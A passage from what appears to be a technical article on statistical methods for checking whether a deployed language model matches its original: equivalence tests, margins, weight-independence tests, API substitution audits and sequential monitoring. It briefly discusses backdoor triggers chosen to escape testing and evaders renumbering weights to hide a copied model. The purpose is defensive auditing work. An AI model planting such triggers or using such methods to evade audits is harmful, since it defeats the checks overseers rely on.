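t₁ = (d̄ + m) / (s / √N)  tests whether the true difference is −m or lower

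t₂ = (m − d̄) / (s / √N)  tests whether the true difference is +m or higher

As before, d̄ is the mean difference, s the standard deviation of the differences and N the number of queries. The tester concludes that the true difference lies between −m and +m only if both tests reject their null hypotheses, which means the larger of the two p-values must be below 5%. Running two tests doesn't raise the error rate, because the true difference can't be both below −m and above +m. At most one null hypothesis is therefore true, and the chance of wrongly rejecting it is at most 5%.

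Suppose a team compares two models on 138 queries and finds a mean gap of −0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.25. The team decided beforehand that a gap of 0.05 would matter. The standard error is 0.25 / √138, or 0.0213.

- The ordinary test gives t = −0.47 and a p-value of about 0.64.
- The first one-sided test gives t₁ = 0.04 / 0.0213 = 1.88 and a p-value of about 0.03.
- The second gives t₂ = 0.06 / 0.0213 = 2.82 and a p-value of about 0.003.

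The equivalence p-value is the larger of the two one-sided p-values, 0.03, so the team can conclude that the mean gap is smaller than 0.05. The team doesn't need the 0.64 for this conclusion. The next table keeps the gap, standard deviation and margin the same and changes only the number of queries.

| Queries | Ordinary p-value | Equivalence p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.24 |
| 138 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
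| 5,000 | 0.005 | practically 0 |

With 20 queries, the ordinary p-value is largest and the evidence of equivalence is weakest. With 5,000 queries, both tests reject their null hypotheses. The models' mean scores differ, but by too little to matter by the team's standard.

A confidence interval gives the same result. The models pass if the 90% interval for the gap lies entirely inside the margin. Here it runs from −0.045 to 0.025, so they pass. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each of the two one-sided tests leaves 5% at its own end. The 95% interval would reach −0.052, just outside the margin.

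SimCT's reversed null hypothesis, discussed earlier, had no stated margin, and without one neither t₁ nor t₂ can be computed.

### How many queries an equivalence test needs

Even if the true gap were zero, the team in the example would have had only about a 50% chance of passing. For an 80% chance when the true gap is zero, it needs

N = 8.56 × (s / m)²

which is 214 queries. If the true gap is 0.025, half the margin, the number rises to about 620. As the true gap approaches the margin, the number grows without limit.

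In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) applied equivalence tests to benchmark accuracy. When both models answer the same questions, the flip rate again replaces the variance s². A hard benchmark can therefore need fewer questions than an easier one if compression flips fewer of its answers. The table shows Singh's figures for a margin of 2 percentage points, based on the median flip rate from public test results.

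| Benchmark | Flip rate | Questions, by Singh's formula | Questions for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 4.8% | 749 | 1,040 |
| GSM8K | 7.7% | 1,184 | 1,640 |
| MMLU | 14.0% | 2,164 | 3,000 |
| All 11 families | 12.0% | 1,855 | 2,570 |

The last column corrects an apparent mistake in Singh's formula, which uses 6.18 instead of 8.56. The formula is meant to give 80% power when the true difference is zero. In that case the observed difference can be too far from zero in either direction, but the formula accounts for only one. The published numbers therefore give about 60% power, and reaching 80% takes nearly 39% more questions.

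Most published evaluations are too small to show either equivalence or a difference. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons of a compressed model with its original on one benchmark. Of those involving community versions of 2023 models, 4.9% passed an equivalence test with a 2-point margin and 26.5% showed a significant difference. For a vendor's more recent versions of Llama 3.1, the figures were 17.2% and 6.1%. Neither result held for 69% of the first group and 78% of the second. The counts imply that 11 comparisons both passed the equivalence test and showed a significant difference, as in the bottom row of the previous table.

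Singh also audited 16 claims from research papers, model cards and vendors' documentation that a compressed model was as good as the original. None was based on a margin set in advance. Ten included no number and used words such as "negligible" instead. Singh doesn't call any of them false, and several are probably true.

As discussed in the previous section, Kübler and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy when Llama 3.1 8B ran in FP8, but that didn't show that FP8 was harmless. An equivalence test on the same data gives a p-value of about 0.007 with a margin of 0.5 points, so the change in average accuracy is smaller than half a point. With a margin of 0.3 points, the p-value is about 0.08, so the data don't support the claim that the change is smaller than 0.3 points.

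### Who sets the margin

Schuirmann said the margin should be set by experts in pharmacy and medicine, "not by the statistician!" The margin is the largest difference a user can tolerate, which can't be calculated from the data. Lakens (2017), whose primer *Equivalence Tests* brought the method to psychologists, similarly recommends setting the margin beforehand at the smallest effect anyone would care about.

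*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) gives an example of how to justify a margin. It tested whether eight models in one group were equivalent on a measure called fidelity deviation, with a margin of 5 percentage points. The gap between this group and another was 30 to 48 points, so a 5-point difference within the group would hardly matter to someone choosing between models. The study also ran the test at 3 and 7 points to see whether the margin affected the result. The 5-point margin is sensible for choosing a model, but a team checking that a deployed copy is faithful would need a different justification, because a 5-point change caused by a faulty deployment could matter a great deal.

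The choice is harder with similarity scores. A 3-point drop in accuracy means three more wrong answers in a hundred, but a drop of 0.03 in SimCT's score is hard to interpret. A team could make such a drop easier to interpret by introducing known faults, such as a wrong temperature or a smaller model, and measuring how much each changes the score.

A tester who chooses the margin after seeing the results can always pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin at which each comparison would have passed, but calls these figures "exclusion bounds" rather than findings of equivalence. In one replication, the estimated effect was only −0.08 standard deviations, but the smallest passing margin was 0.43, so the paper treats the result as inconclusive.

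Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, think researchers should report such a bound, which would be 0.045 in the worked example, instead of using a fixed margin. They argue that a fixed margin is rarely easy to defend and that few decisions depend on one exact value. Readers can apply their own standard to the bound, and if the harm from a difference grows with its size, a bound on the difference also limits the harm. Earlier critics objected that a repeat of the study would fail at the reported margin about half the time, which they thought unacceptable for confirming a claim. Koobs and Koning reply that the bound still lies above the true effect at least 95% of the time, which they consider more useful than a verdict at a margin nobody believes in.

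Their argument is convincing for a published report with many readers. A deployment team that must accept or reject a copy still needs a cut-off, and it should write it down before seeing the scores. The team can also report the bound. The 95% guarantee also holds only if the confidence level is chosen in advance. Koobs and Koning offer a different calculation for people who want to choose it afterwards.

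### A margin on a score need not bound behaviour

Passing an equivalence test establishes a fact about one average. A model can stay well within the margin and still behave differently.

Two models can have the same accuracy but answer differently, because gains and losses can cancel. In 145 of Singh's 1,707 comparisons, the compressed model and the original had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. In the most extreme case, out of 198 questions, a compressed 7-billion-weight model got 17.17% wrong that the original had got right, and got the same number right that the original had got wrong. The FP8 version of Llama that passed at half a point had flipped 8.71% of its answers.

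The score itself may also fail to reflect a difference between the models. When model A answers "yes" half the time and model B always answers "yes", the A–A and A–B match rates are equal, as the first section showed. With enough such queries, an equivalence test on those scores would pass at any margin, however small, even though B never answers "no".

Averages can also hide bad cases. On a scale from 0 to 1, a mean drop just below 0.05 could come from a small loss on every query or from total failure on nearly 5% of them. Adding the standard deviation doesn't fully solve this. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, compare a normal distribution with a Poisson distribution, both with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. If scores below zero are unsafe, about 16% of the normal distribution is unsafe, but none of the Poisson distribution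 is.

Finally, the margin holds only for a given scoring method. Singh raised one model's measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 23.2% to 56.6% by changing only the rule that extracts the final answer from the text.

### Rare cases

Suppose B behaves exactly like A except on 1 prompt in 10,000, where it gives dangerous advice. The chance that 138 random prompts include at least one of these is

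1 − 0.9999^138 ≈ 1.4%

The tester needs about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one dangerous prompt. A service with a million requests a day would receive about 100 dangerous prompts daily.

A model can pass even if the test includes such a prompt. On a scale from 0 to 1, one query out of 138 can move the mean by at most 0.007, well inside a margin of 0.05. To find the fault, the tester would have to look at individual answers. If all 138 look fine, and one answer is enough to recognise the fault, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 2.1% of prompts trigger it.

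These figures assume that the tester draws prompts at random from those users send. A tester who knows which topics to test can do much better. If the dangerous prompts all concern one medicine, for example, 138 questions about that medicine will probably reveal the fault. A backdoor is harder to find, because whoever planted it can choose a trigger phrase that no tester would think of. Richter and colleagues say that their test isn't designed to detect such isolated changes, and the same is true of any test that averages over ordinary prompts.

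### Tests of independent training

A small p-value can support the claim that two models are connected if the null hypothesis is that they are unconnected. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) test whether two models started training from independent random weights. Their method requires the weights of both models.

The test relies on the numbering of units inside a layer being arbitrary. Training starts from random weights and treats all units alike, so every numbering of a model's units was equally likely.

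1. Measure how similar the weights of the two models are, comparing unit 1 with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on.
2. Renumber the first model's units at random, which doesn't change its answers, and measure the similarity again.
3. Repeat this, say, 99 times, and find where the original similarity ranks among the 100 values.

If the models are independent, the similarity under the original numbering is equally likely to have any rank among the renumberings, so the p-value is uniform. If one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, units with the same number still correspond, so the original numbering gives a far higher similarity than the renumberings do. With 99 renumberings, the p-value can't go below 0.01. A faster version pairs each unit with its closest match in the other model, checks whether the matches follow the original order, and combines the results from all layers. It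 can also give much smaller p-values.

Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, or 210 pairs. It gave extremely small p-values for all 69 related pairs. One of the related models, Llemma, started from Llama 2 and was trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, came from Llama 2 70B.

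Someone trying to hide a copy can defeat this version by renumbering the units. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test that first realigns the units, using two sets of internal values that an evader would have to renumber together. This test has no exact guarantee, but its results were close to uniformly distributed on 141 independent pairs and almost zero on all the related ones. It can also compare models of different sizes, and it matched layers of Llama 3.2 3B to the layers of Llama 3.1 8B they came from.

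A small p-value here is evidence that two models share ancestry, but it doesn't show that they are the same. Llemma and Llama 2 are related but give different answers, and a copy of a model retrained to be harmful would also get a tiny p-value. Conversely, a model trained to imitate another's answers counts as independent if it started from its own random weights, however similarly the two behave. A tester who has both sets of weights can check whether the models are identical by comparing the files.

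The method can't be adapted to text alone. Renumbering doesn't change a model's answers, so every renumbered copy's outputs would be equally similar to the other model's, and there would be nothing to rank.

### Allowing for harmless variation

With enough data, an ordinary test will detect differences that no user cares about. For example, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked Llama 3 8B "RA Fisher was a statistician. Was he great?" and then repeated the question with "R.A." in place of "RA". They collected 168,700 answers to each version, and the model said yes 87.0% of the time to the first and 94.8% to the second. By the usual formula, about 210 answers to each question would be enough to detect a gap of that size. The caption to their chart gives the second question as "Was he a great man?", so the full stops may not explain the whole gap.

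Their solution is a composite null hypothesis, which covers every wording the user considers equivalent. Gao and colleagues' API audit used a small one, with the 32-bit and 16-bit weights as its two members. Acharyya and colleagues don't know in advance what share of yeses each wording produces, so they have to estimate it:

1. Draw m wordings at random from the acceptable set and ask each one r times.
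2. Ask the new question r times.
3. Find the acceptable wording whose share of yeses is closest to the new question's.
4. Reject if even that one is further away than a threshold ε.

A small pilot run, with 20 wordings and 50 answers to each, helps to choose m, r and ε for a given budget. In the experiment, the acceptable set combined titles, spellings of Fisher's name and phrases such as "worked as a biostatistician". With this set, the test rarely rejected the change from "RA" to "R.A.". It rejected the change from "statistician" to "eugenicist" and, with a large budget, the change from "statistician" to "geneticist".

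This tolerance requires many answers. The smallest number for which the theory guaranteed a false alarm rate of 10% was 2 million. Generating the full set of answers took about 100 hours on one GPU and cost about $200. The test also becomes less sensitive as the acceptable set grows. In one run, the acceptable wordings got a yes between about 90% and 100% of the time, and ε was 0.085, so a new question that got a yes 82% of the time could easily pass. The method so far covers only yes-or-no answers, and its guarantee assumes that the shares of yeses are spread evenly over their range, which they weren't in the experiment.

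The examples compare two questions put to one model, but the same problem arises when endpoints add different hidden instructions. In *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, Helm and Priebe (2026) apply the idea to market research with simulated customers, where the conclusion can also depend on arbitrary wording.

### An audit with an unknown temperature

*API-TAIL*, the October 2026 audit, uses a composite null to catch a provider who sends some requests to a cheaper model. An honest provider may use an unknown temperature, which makes every answer slightly more or less probable under the claimed model. Sending some requests to a substitute leaves most answers unaffected but adds a few that are very improbable under the claimed model. The audit removes the effect of temperature and then counts the very improbable answers.

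The tester sends 200 different prompts once each and runs a local copy of the claimed model over the answers. Each answer gets a score at each temperature from 0.30 to 1.80:

z = Σ (s_t − H_t) / √(Σ v_t)

Here s_t is the surprisal of token t, which is minus the logarithm of its probability under the claimed model. H_t and v_t are the expected value and variance of the surprisal at that point under the same model. If an answer has a total surprisal of 42, and the expected total is 25 with a standard deviation of 5, its score is 3.4.

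The audit picks the temperature at which the 200 scores add up to nearly zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3, and flags the endpoint if the count exceeds a limit. To set the limit, the team simulated honest audits under 16 to 19 acceptable configurations, which differed in temperature, truncation rule, repetition penalty, system prompt and precision. For each configuration, they found the count that honest audits exceed at most 5% of the time, and they used the highest of these counts as the limit. The limits were between 5 and 8 answers out of 200.

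The team tested 26 honest endpoints serving Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B. The highest false alarm rate was 6.9%, above the 5% target but within the 10% the team had allowed. The next table shows how often the audit detected a substitute model that answered 10% of 200 requests in place of Qwen3.8-27B.

| Substitute | Answers up to 30 tokens | Answers up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
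| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |

At the 10% rate, about 20 of the 200 answers come from the substitute. The limit for Qwen with short answers was 7, so roughly eight of those 20 have to stand out. Answers from a different family of models usually stand out, but answers from the previous release of the same model often don't. The 0% detection rate in the second row reflects a real weakness of the test, since sending 400 requests, or diverting a quarter of them, never raised it above 7%.

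When the team fixed the temperature at 1 instead of fitting it, the limit had to cover every acceptable temperature at once, and the audit lost all its power in three of the four combinations of model and answer length.

Which endpoints count as honest depends on which configurations the team accepts. Repetition and presence penalties discourage a model from reusing words. When the team left them out of the acceptable set, the audit flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint 27% of the time on short answers. Another endpoint, which openly adds its own system prompt, failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Whether those failures are false alarms depends on whether the customer minds the system prompt. The acceptable set also included 8-bit and 4-bit weights, so a pass is not evidence that the provider serves the model at full precision.

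Rejecting a composite null is more meaningful because it is evidence against every acceptable version of the model at once, but a pass is still only a lack of such evidence.

### Repeated checks

A customer who worries about silent updates will test an endpoint again and again. Thirty independent tests at the 5% level produce at least one false alarm with probability

1 − 0.95^30 ≈ 79%

even if the model never changes. Equivalence tests have the opposite problem. If a provider's model is right at the margin and the provider repeats the test until it passes, it can succeed within 30 attempts up to 79% of the time. A Bonferroni correction for 30 tests would require a p-value below 0.0017 each time, but someone who monitors an endpoint indefinitely has no fixed number of tests to correct for.

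Richter and colleagues solve this with a sequential test, which stays valid however often the tester looks at the results. They describe it as a series of bets against the null hypothesis, starting with a wealth of 1:

1. Send a new prompt to the original model and to the current one.
2. Score both answers for one kind of behaviour, such as toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1. Call the scores b and b′.
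3. Feed both scores to a small neural network φ, which has learned from the earlier prompts to give higher values to the original model's scores than to the current model's.
4. Multiply the wealth by (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε).
5. Raise an alarm if the wealth reaches 20. Otherwise, train φ on the new scores as well and continue.

The tolerance ε is the largest distance between the two sets of scores that the tester will accept. This distance is defined like the MMD, as the largest gap in average φ that any allowed network could produce between the two sets. If the true distance is at most ε, each bet multiplies the wealth by at most (1 + ε) / exp(ε) on average, which is never more than 1. By Ville's inequality, the wealth then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however many prompts are used.

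If the models differ enough for the wealth to grow by 3% per prompt, it reaches 20 and raises an alarm after about 100 prompts. A later change takes longer to detect because dividing by exp(ε) shrinks the wealth before the change occurs. With ε = 0.0038 and no gains from betting, the wealth falls to 0.022 after 1,000 prompts. Wealth growing by 3% per prompt then takes about 230 more prompts to reach 20.

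In the first experiments, Richter and colleagues set ε to zero and removed the safety training from Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B by fine-tuning them on harmful answers, saving ten checkpoints of each. For Llama, the test detected even the checkpoints closest to the original in almost 80% of runs, using up to 2,000 prompts. When they compared each original model with itself, the test raised a false alarm in 1 of 24 runs for Llama and in none for the other two. Repeating an ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov test after every batch gave two false alarms each for Llama and Gemma and none for Mistral. Repeated testing is mathematically known to inflate the false alarm rate, but 24 runs are too few to demonstrate this.

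The second set of experiments used a tolerance, ε. The team set it at 0.0038 after measuring how much Llama 3 8B's output shifts when its temperature, top-p and answer length change. Five versions of the model, fine-tuned on tasks such as translation and writing code, all differed from the original by more than this, and the test detected each one in every run. The detection rate fell as the team raised ε towards each version's measured distance.

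Setting the tolerance from a harmless change is a good way to resolve who sets the margin. But the tolerance then depends partly on how much data the tester used to measure it, because the estimated distance kept growing as the network φ saw more data.

The tolerance also works in the opposite direction from an equivalence margin. The null hypothesis is that the change is at most ε, so an alarm is evidence of a larger change, but the lack of an alarm is not evidence of a smaller one. In one experiment, the team set ε to 0.0604, the distance between Llama 3 70B with and without worked examples in the prompt, and compared Llama's translations with those of Aya 35B, another company's model. The test never raised an alarm in ten runs of up to 600 prompts, although the average translation scores were 0.079 and 0.123.

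A tester who wants to monitor for sameness instead needs a sequential equivalence test. Koobs and Koning derive one from the same betting idea. In their test, wealth grows as the data rule out differences larger than the margin. The tester can keep adding queries until the evidence is strong enough, without raising the chance of a false pass above 5%.
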